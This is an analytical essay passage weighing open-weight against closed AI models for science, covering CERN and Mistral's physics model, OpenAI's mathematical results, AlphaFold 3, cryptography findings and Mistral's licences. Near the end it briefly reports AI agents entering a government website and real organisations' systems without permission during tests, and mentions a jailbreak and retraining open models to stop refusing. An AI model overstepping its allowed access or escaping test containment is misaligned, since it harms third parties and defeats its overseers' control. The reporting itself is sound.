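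A model trained on simulations also inherits their errors. If the simulated detector is slightly cleaner than the real one, the model may do worse on real collisions than in training, so physicists would have to check it against recorded data. Others have tried learning from recorded data directly, as in *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data* (Gonçalves, September 2026), which presented a model trained on heavy-ion collision data that CERN had made public.

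Particle physics probably wouldn't stall without CERN's model. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 with a chain of separate algorithms, which they have kept improving since, often with machine learning. CERN hopes for more than speed, and wrote in its AI strategy that AI could enable "qualitatively new modes of scientific discovery" by revealing patterns that traditional methods can't reach. If the model finds a new particle that the old chain would have missed, it will pass the ten-year test. The model doesn't exist yet, so the claim is a forecast.

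### The "first foundation model for collider physics"

CERN called the planned system "the first foundation model for collider physics", which is wrong as worded. According to the review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a foundation model must have broad initial training, then be adapted to a new task and do better at it than a model without that training. Several academic models had been built this way before October 2026.

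Berkeley Lab described OmniLearn, a 2024 model for jets, as proof that foundation models could be accurate enough for particle physics. OmniJet-α, another model for jets, learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. HEP-JEPA learned from 100 million jets, and its paper is subtitled "A foundation model for collider physics". EveNet followed in January 2026, trained on 500 million simulated collisions. CERN's own staff knew this work well; Moneta, who works there, covered both OmniLearn and OmniJet-α in a lecture.

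CERN may be right in a narrower sense. The models for jets start near the end of the chain, after other algorithms have turned detector signals into particles, and CERN wants its model to learn the whole chain. Until recently there was little public data for that, because earlier collections of simulated collisions contained only the finished particles and jets. *ColliderML* (Murnane, Gessinger-Befurt and colleagues, 2025) released a million simulated collisions that include the detector signals. CERN plans to use billions. "The first foundation model for the whole of collider reconstruction" would be a fair description if the partners build it.

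The predecessors also matter for Mensch's argument because they were made mostly by academic researchers and none was a frontier model. Berkeley Lab called OmniLearn "relatively compact". CERN's model will be larger but also specialised, so its success would be evidence for foundation models rather than frontier ones. The protein-design work supports the same distinction, since specialised models did the designing and Claude, the frontier model, coordinated them.

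### What it costs to be four months behind

The remaining question is whether scientists who do need a general-purpose model need the best one. In September 2026, Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, Baba Aissa reported. Two months earlier, Mozilla had described the gap as 3% in performance, which sounds much smaller.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows one way to convert a performance gap into months. It takes an open model's score on an index that combines several tests, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two release dates. For example, in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Mozilla may have used another index or averaged several models, but any lag in months depends on a comparison of this kind.

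Such a figure measures only past progress. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, the closed model Fable 5 had reached 60, and the calculation can't show how long open models will take to match that score. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. When Epoch tested models on its own research work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well. Scientists may therefore notice a bigger gap than they would expect from the average.

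An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of how much working time the gap adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how researchers had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Some worked with Fable 5, from June 2026, and others with Opus 4.6, from February. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so four months of AI progress saved them almost half a working day.

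Both models in that experiment were closed, but AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. The comparison therefore resembles the choice between open and closed models that a researcher faced in June. The experiment was a pilot with a single programming task, and Fable is a bigger improvement over Opus than most new releases, so a typical four-month gap may make less difference. Saving a few hours at a computer would also matter little in a laboratory where an experiment takes three weeks.

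According to NeuronFeed, open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones, so a laboratory could spend the difference on more attempts. But running Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, requires at least 64 specialised processors, which few university departments have.

If two groups are trying to settle the same conjecture, having a better model four months earlier can determine which one publishes first, and the other will have wasted its year. For science as a whole, the conjecture is settled either way, and a delay of four months, or even seven, is far inside the ten-year limit. As long as open models stay this close behind, AI may be indispensable to some results in mathematics, but *frontier* models only bring them forward by months.

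Published lags compare models that people can use, but much of the new mathematics came from models that companies had not released, which favours Mensch's argument. For instance, thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra. Open models are therefore more than 4.4 months behind the best model in existence. If the gap is not much longer than that, open-weight models should be producing results like those of 6 October by about the middle of 2027. If they still can't by the end of that year, the case that scientific progress depends on frontier models in particular will be considerably stronger.

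## What closed companies withhold, and whether that harms science

A closed company may withhold any of five things, and scientists lose something different with each. Suppose its model designs an enzyme that digests polyester.

- The *result* is the enzyme itself, written out as a sequence of amino acids. If the company keeps it secret, nobody else can make it, test it or improve it, and other chemists may spend years looking for something that already exists.
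- The *method that found it* includes the prompts, the failed attempts and the computing time. Chemists who have only the enzyme can use it, but they can't tell whether the model succeeded on its third attempt or its three-thousandth, so they don't know whether the same approach is worth trying on nylon.
- The *weights* would let chemists run the model themselves, keep a copy that never changes and study how it works inside.
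- The *training data and recipe* would show whether the model had already seen a nearly identical enzyme. They would also help another group to train a better model.
- *Access* lets a chemist put her own question to the model. A company can sell access and keep everything else, or publish the enzyme and let nobody use the model at all.

Publishing an enzyme's sequence costs a company much less than releasing a model's weights. It can patent the enzyme and then publish the sequence on a single page, but it earns its money from the weights.

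### OpenAI's mathematical results

OpenAI's proofs are the clearest example of a company publishing results while withholding the model that found them. In August 2026 the company released solutions to ten open problems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, credited it with attaching Lean proofs and declining to claim human authorship. But the manuscripts named no one readers could contact with questions. OpenAI also put the cost at roughly $2,000 per problem without saying how many problems the model had failed to solve, so readers could not work out the full cost of each solution. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported that some mathematicians objected more strongly.

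OpenAI also withheld results for a short time. On 21 September it announced in a notice, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Its big release of solutions followed on 6 October. During those 15 days, a doctoral student working on a famous problem couldn't know whether OpenAI already had the answer. She might have kept working on a problem that was already solved, or given up one that was still open. Two weeks of this does little damage, but a company that announced results and then withheld them for two years could drive researchers out of whole areas.

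Nine prominent researchers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, formed an independent advisory group, AGMAI, after OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an advisory board. They accept no payment. More than 600 people answered their survey about how AI companies should release mathematics. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community can't use. The rest of the paper gives advice to companies that continue this testing.

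OpenAI consulted the group and carried on. The table compares the group's advice with what OpenAI did a week later, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the analysis by Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an internal model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking into alternatives |
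| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| State the time taken and the cost | Gave estimates, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published the number it attempted, about 4,000 |
| Supply machine-checked proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42% of results |
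| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Mathematicians therefore got the results but only a small part of the method. Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report, concluded that OpenAI had fallen short of the group's standards. AGMAI itself left that judgement to the mathematical community.

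The day after the release, the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the system's architecture, training or failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted, but right about the rest. A mathematician can use a proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, but an AI researcher needs those details to tell whether the model reasons well in general or OpenAI has found a clever way of exploiting Lean. Withholding them therefore harms computer science first. It also keeps chemists and historians from knowing whether the model could help them, because only a general ability would.

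Many mathematicians complained mainly about how companies were producing and announcing solutions, rather than about secrecy. On 11 September, five weeks before Mensch's op-ed, Le Monde published a French version of a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao (2026) posted the English text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argued that a solved problem is valuable mainly as a sign that people have understood something new. In their view, companies were announcing solutions too quickly to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work they built on, and the mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground.

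More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already fill thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

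Whoever is right, publishing OpenAI's weights wouldn't solve the medallists' problem and would probably make it worse, because thousands more people could produce proofs that nobody understands.

Unequal access is closer to Mensch's concern. The mathematician Capucci (2026) summarised AGMAI's advice and agreed that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, explained that this is meant to prevent a hierarchy in world science. But this demand doesn't require open weights either, because a company can provide equal access through an ordinary online service if the price is low enough and it favours no one.

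OpenAI has moved some way towards its critics' position. On 26 October it announced three further discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. OpenAI thus concedes much of the medallists' argument, because data has to be understood before it becomes science.

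OpenAI also offers 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. UNESCO counted almost nine million researchers worldwide in 2018, so the offer would reach about one in ninety. It is generous to those researchers, but OpenAI selects the institutions that can take part.

Mathematicians do not seem to regard the weights as the main issue. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists their seven top recommendations. The seven include lasting partnerships with industry and government, guided by mathematicians, as well as better repositories and more support for young researchers. None is a call for companies to publish their weights.

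### AlphaFold 3

Biologists have had more direct experience of being unable to run a model themselves. AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code. DeepMind instead offered a free web server, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a short list of drug-like molecules.

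Those limits ruled out a lot of research. A laboratory with 10,000 candidate drugs would have needed almost three years to test them at ten a day, and the server wouldn't have accepted most of them anyway. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to Nature, arguing that others couldn't properly check the work or build on it. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code for non-commercial use in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights.

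By then, other groups were rebuilding the model from the paper, which described the method in detail. The start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, under a licence that also allows commercial use.

This is good evidence that closure can harm science. Biologists lost about six months, and several teams spent money and computing time recreating something that already existed. The damage stayed small because DeepMind had published most of the recipe. OpenAI hasn't published the recipe for its mathematical model, so outsiders can't rebuild that model in the same way. Over several years, a detailed recipe may therefore be more useful to science than a set of weights, which better models will soon overtake.

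The AlphaFold 3 episode shows that scientists can sometimes get a closed model opened by protesting, at least when a journal they all depend on has broken with its usual practice. But AlphaFold 3 is a specialised model, so the episode can't show what science loses when a company closes a general-purpose one.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, includes both published and secret results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks in detail. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The second works against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer of the repeated rounds that scramble data. Researchers often attack such versions to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

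On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Engineers want to use it because it should resist quantum computers. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026), one paper describes a new attack, while the others support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the new US standards.

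Five days later, by contrast, Anthropic withheld most details of its findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI, it disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They said only that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards.

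Across the three cases, Anthropic seems to consistently publish attacks that put no system in use at risk and keep the others secret.

Under this rule, cryptographers can't check the December findings, look for related weaknesses or learn which of their assumptions failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms. He hoped that, at best, cryptographers would gain real confidence in the problems that survive and the research literature would become more robust, but secret findings add nothing to that literature.

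Publishing now would still be reckless. A company can repair a faulty program in days, but fixing a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics requires replacing the algorithm everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace it in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks will probably take longer. Even after everyone has switched, publication could expose old messages that somebody recorded as they crossed the internet.

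This case also supports keeping the *weights* closed, since anyone who could run the unreleased models might find the same flaws. But the secrecy may not last, because two companies made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could. If open-weight models match OpenAI's October mathematics by mid-2027, they may be able to find the flaws at about the time the two companies finish their own repairs.

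Mensch couldn't have known about the statement when he wrote the op-ed, but it is the best counterexample to the claim that companies should always publish what their models discover.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access can also end against the company's wishes. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

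The government used its powers over exports, and Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. The letter cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) wrote that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, and that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

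Anthropic disputed the danger. It had examined a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

The company promised in its statement only to restore access as soon as possible, so the statement doesn't show how long the suspension lasted. Anthropic was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, to the general public by 9 November.

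FW.MEDIA's *Washington interdit Mythos 5* (2026) called the Mythos 5 ban the first recall of a frontier model already in use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be especially awkward for science. A typical physics group in Chicago might include an Indian postdoc, two Chinese doctoral students and an Italian professor, and a future order might let only some of them use the group's main tool.

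The immediate harm to research was probably small. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few scientists can have built a project around it. If the order had come after a year of use, it could have stopped thousands of projects at once.

Such an order would not have affected a laboratory with its own copy of an open-weight model. This is a valid argument for open weights even if no company behaves badly. But a government that can restrict access to a closed model might also forbid a company to publish the next model's weights.

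### The case for withholding

The main argument for keeping models closed is the danger of misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut off an attacker. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Once the weights are public, a criminal can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and run it where the company can neither monitor it nor cut off access.

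Governments share the concern. In June, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement on AI-powered cyberattacks, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

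The intelligence agencies' warnings are harder to discount than those of the AI companies, which benefit if people believe that their products are powerful and that only they can handle them safely. The December findings also carry more weight than a general warning because, according to the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, the US government referred to them when it called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

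The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, details of attacks on systems in use and perhaps training recipes. But it does not obviously explain why OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, since a prompt about an equation in pure mathematics is unlikely to help a criminal. Commercial secrecy or lack of effort is a likelier explanation.

The second argument is cost. Collas cites an estimate that each version of a frontier model costs $200–500 million to develop and lasts about six months. The company must therefore earn back roughly $33–83 million a month. If it published the weights at release, a competitor could offer the same model for little more than the price of running it, because the competitor would have no development costs to recover. If companies stopped training such models as a result, scientists would have fewer to use, whether open or closed.

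But if a model loses most of its commercial value after six months, the company could publish the weights then. Historians who want to repeat a colleague's dating of letters need the model that colleague used, even if it is old, and a delayed release would let them use it at little cost to the company. Delay does less to address concerns about misuse, because an old model can still be dangerous.

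Finally, a defender of closure can point out that scientists often don't need access to a model to check what it produced. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Collas wrote that a mathematician needs "No API key, no compute parity, no permission" to check one. (An API key is the password a program uses to access an online service.) By 10 October, four days after OpenAI's release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research mathematics.

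Lean can check a proof, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one mathematicians were asking about. If somebody enters "every even number" where the original problem concerned every number, Lean may accept a proof of the wrong theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet compared OpenAI's formal statements with the original problems, but anyone who knows the field can do so without the model.

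Collas argues that in every discipline except mathematics, researchers who want to check an AI company's claims must ask for access, which the company can quietly withdraw. He is right about claims about the model itself, such as how often its diagnoses are correct, but he overstates the contrast when the model has produced something others can test. If Claude designs a protein, any well-equipped laboratory can make it and see whether it binds, just as any mathematician can check a proof. Keeping a model closed does the most harm when the finding is the model's own judgement, as when a historian relies on it to date letters or a doctor relies on it to read scans.

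In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for safety checks on the most powerful systems but wrote that he was not arguing for a ban on open-weight models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026).

### The replies of Mensch and LeCun

Mensch distrusts the motive behind such proposals, as his charge of "marketing of fear", which franceinfo reported on 10 June, made clear.

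That charge became harder to sustain two days later, when the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic insisted that the danger was smaller than officials believed. A company that wanted only to frighten people would be unlikely to argue this. Mensch could answer that Anthropic favors rules that burden its competitors but objects when it bears the burden itself. It is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic's warnings could be true even if the company profits from them.

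On 29 September he made a different accusation, telling CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the background. The day before his remark, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had got into an Australian government website without permission. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and entered the systems of real organisations.

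One of Mensch's charges suggests that companies exaggerate the danger, and the other that they are careless about it. The two are consistent if he thinks the danger comes mainly from how companies build and supervise agents. He told CNBC that agents with many tools can do unexpected things, and that companies need systems to contain them. If that is his view, keeping the weights secret offers little protection, since the agents that broke into other people's systems all belonged to companies with closed models.

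That is a strong point, but it doesn't show that open models are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic could at least shut their agents down. If a stranger runs an open model without supervision, perhaps nobody else can stop it. Mensch also has a commercial interest here, because Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring agents.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and co-founder of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, attacked Amodei more fiercely on 22 November. He accused Amodei of stoking fears for years to get open models restricted, and called this a new form of "medieval obscurantism". He compared it to a ban on printing Arabic texts, which he said the Ottoman Empire imposed because it wanted to keep control over dogma.

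The comparison matters to science because people who control a means of spreading knowledge have often described their control as protection, and nobody can list in advance the discoveries that a restriction prevents. But an AI agent, unlike a printed book that explains how to pick a lock, can pick ten thousand locks itself. LeCun was also reacting to a roughly three-year-old video of Amodei warning members of Congress about open weights. Amodei's July post, in which he denied wanting a ban, is a better guide to his current position.

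How Amodei's proposal would affect open-weight models depends largely on what the safety checks would require. If a regulator tests whether a model's safeguards can withstand a determined attacker, every powerful open-weight model would fail, because the attacker can remove the safeguards, and the proposal would become the ban that LeCun fears. If the regulator instead tests whether the model, with its safeguards removed, would give criminals much more help than they can already get, many open models could pass, including most of those that a biologist or a historian would want to use.

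## How open Mistral is

Mistral publishes the weights of its main language models, sells some specialised models only as a service, and reveals little about its training data or methods. Whether it meets the op-ed's standard depends on which "advances" Mensch thinks companies should share.

### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On its page of open models, Mistral still says it believes in "the power of openness and broad distribution".

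The company soon began to charge for its larger models. It launched the first Mistral Large in February 2024 as a paid service, without publishing the weights. Five months later it published the weights of Large 2 under a research licence, and companies had to buy a separate licence for commercial use. By 2025, Mistral's documentation page *Model weights* listed Mistral 7B, Mistral Small and several other models under Apache 2.0, and Mistral Large under the research licence. Codestral, a model for writing code, had a third licence, for "non-production" use.

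A research licence hardly restricts a chemist while she works at a university. But if she founds a company to sell the catalyst-design tool she built on the model, she has to negotiate with Mistral or start again with another model.

In December 2025 Mistral became more generous, releasing Large 3, its most capable model at the time, and three smaller Ministral models, all under Apache 2.0 (Mistral, 2025). The same month it released Devstral 2, another model for code, on stricter terms. The Stack's *Mistral's latest open-weights coding model has a new license with revenue limits* reported that only companies with monthly revenue under $20 million could use it freely. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) also applies the limit to a user's employer. Many large universities take in more than $240 million a year, so a physicist at one might have needed permission if Mistral counts a university's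 income as company revenue.

The table shows Mistral's main text models and its document reader as of November 2026, plus two older models that Mistral's *Models Overview* lists as deprecated or retired.

| Model | Licence | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight | Public since 29 October 2026 | Free, except for companies that sell access to hosted models |
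| Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Public | Free |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | Apache 2.0 | Public | Free |
| OCR 4.1, which reads documents | Commercial terms | Mistral offers it as a service | Paid |
| Mistral Large 3 (deprecated or retired) | Apache 2.0 | Public | Free |
| Devstral 2 (deprecated or retired) | Modified MIT | Public | Free below $20 million in monthly revenue |

Mistral also restricts some of its specialised models. According to RGB's *What Mistral AI builds*, it publishes no weights for Codestral or its embedding and moderation models, and it bars commercial use of Voxtral TTS, which generates speech.

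Mistral replaces its models quickly. It retired Large 2 after about eight months and began to withdraw Large 3 less than a year after releasing it. Scientists who kept copies of those two models can go on using them, but they can't do the same with OCR 4.0, which is also on Mistral's retirement list. A historian who used OCR 4.0 to transcribe 4,000 handwritten letters depends on Mistral just as she would on OpenAI.

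### The Large 4 licence

On the day of the op-ed, Mistral's best model was still closed. Mistral had released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, but people could use it only through the company's service. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted on 9 October that the announcement used "open-weight" six times while the documentation listed the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

A delay of about three weeks did science very little harm. Mistral explained in its October announcement that the reason was that it was first testing the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, who received a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". OpenAI had planned something similar for Astra. Mistral therefore accepts that a developer may have to keep a powerful model closed while it looks for dangers, but it disagrees with its American competitors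 about how long that should last.

The licence that eventually came with the weights is short. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that it lets people use, change, retrain and pass on the model, commercially or not. The exception is any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means it lets customers access a model on its computers and largely control the inputs. Such a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4, even one unrelated to hosting.

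A biotechnology firm can therefore run Large 4 on its own machines to plan experiments, and it can sell laboratory software in which the model performs fixed tasks. A cloud company can't offer Large 4 to its customers without Mistral's agreement. Cornelißen notes that the boundary is vague for products that let customers type almost anything, because the licence doesn't define how much control customers may have.

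Most scientists will never notice this restriction, but it may affect some indirectly. A national computing centre that runs Large 4 for universities that can't afford the hardware may need a licence if it bills them by the hour. It probably doesn't need one if the service is free, since the restriction covers only commercial use. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is more lenient towards small hosts and requires an agreement only from groups with more than $20 million in revenue.

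### What Mistral publishes about data and methods

When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, Mensch said that "open source is essential" to keep the best AI from being concentrated in a few hands (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). Large 4 is open-weight rather than open-source, because its licence excludes some uses and Mistral has not published enough about the training data for anyone to study or rebuild the model.

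In its announcements, Mistral describes that data only in general terms. The company says a significant share was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. It also says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Mistral calls this "clear lineage from inception to release", but the location of the training doesn't show which books, papers and websites the model learned from.

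Earlier models, including those under Apache 2.0, have the same gap. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found public weights for Large 3 but no training code, no paper and no information on training data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, which describes the smaller model, lists the data collection method as undisclosed. None of the language models in the table is therefore fully open-source.

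Writing on the index's website the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of "open-washing", or passing off open-weight models as open-source ones. He argued that this hurts projects that do publish their data by drawing attention away from them. He also wrote that nobody can truly evaluate a model's performance without documented data.

Liesenfeld worries that a model may have seen the test questions in training. If a chemist asks Large 4 to predict the melting points of 200 compounds and it gets 190 right, it may understand some chemistry, or it may have read the table she took them from. The chemist could make ten new compounds and measure them herself, and some testing companies keep their questions private for this reason, so Liesenfeld's word "impossible" is too strong. These solutions take time and money, though, and a historian who wants to test a model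 on eighteenth-century letters can't make new ones.

Mistral has also kept most of its methods private. Between the preview and the final release, it trained Large 4 for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%. Other researchers would benefit from knowing which tasks Mistral chose and how it graded them. In October the company promised to share details of the model's architecture and this later stage of training, but it had not yet published its full technical report when it released the weights.

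Mistral mostly meets its own standard if Mensch's complaint in Le Monde was about weights, but it resembles the companies he criticised if he meant methods, at least until it publishes the report. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish research papers, so Mistral differs from them mainly in releasing weights.

### Is Large 4 a frontier model?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines the results of several tests in its Intelligence Index. Cornelißen gives these scores from version 5 of the index, as of 29 October 2026:

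| Model | Developer | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open-weight | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | Open-weight | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open-weight | 26 |

Large 4 is not a frontier model. It scored less than half as much as the leader and trailed three Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are 4.4 months behind, so on this index Mistral is further behind than that.

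The apparent gap also depends a lot on the test. In September, Goodtech's *L'IA ouverte talonne les géants propriétaires* (2026) celebrated a gap of only six points between the best open and closed models on version 4.2 of the same index. GLM-5.3 had 59.5 points then, against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later GLM-5.3 had 32 points and was 27 behind the leader. New closed models may account for part of the wider gap, but they can't have lowered GLM's own score, so the new version of the index is evidently much harder. A harder test can widen the gap between two models even if neither model has changed.

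This is a problem for the argument that open models are already good enough for research. They may be nearly as good as frontier models at summarising papers and fixing code but still fall far behind on the hardest problems, where a frontier model is most likely to be indispensable.

Mistral's strongest claim concerns programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Large 4 scored 41%, one point ahead of GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Moonshot had already announced an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 67%.

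Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, went further and told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding". But in Mistral's own chart, Large 4 scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

Large 4 has a practical advantage for universities. It needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, while Kimi K3 needs at least 64. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four. Eight processors are still expensive, but a large department could plausibly buy them or share them with a neighbouring one. University researchers may find Large 4 more useful than a stronger model that only a data centre can run.

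### Whether CERN's model will be open

CERN and Mistral have not promised to release the planned physics model's weights, code or training data, and they have not named a licence. Porcari's remark about sharing could mean a full public release or a service open only to CERN's own experiments.

A physicist at another laboratory would want the weights so that she could adapt the model to her own detector with a little extra training. She would also want the code, to check how CERN and Mistral trained the model, and the simulated collisions, to retrain it after correcting an error in the simulation. CERN could publish the simulated collisions without disclosing anything of Mistral's, and it has released real collision data before.

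This would be the easiest model for Mistral to use to do what the op-ed seems to ask of others. The two main arguments for keeping models closed hardly apply to it, because criminals have no use for a program that identifies muons and few customers would pay for one. The only obvious commercial reason to withhold it is that Mistral may learn something about training on simulated physics that it can sell to BMW or Airbus. Even then, Mistral could publish the physics model and keep the industrial versions closed.

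The model from Mistral and CERN will be a much better example for Mensch's argument than Large 4 if they release its weights and code under a permissive licence, but a better example for his critics if they keep it closed.

### Mensch's campaign for open models

The op-ed was part of a campaign. In January 2026 Mensch was already describing AI models as commodities, goods like wheat or copper that buyers can get from many suppliers at similar prices. He addressed companies in July, Mistral addressed the US government later that month, and Mensch turned to science in the op-ed on 15 October.

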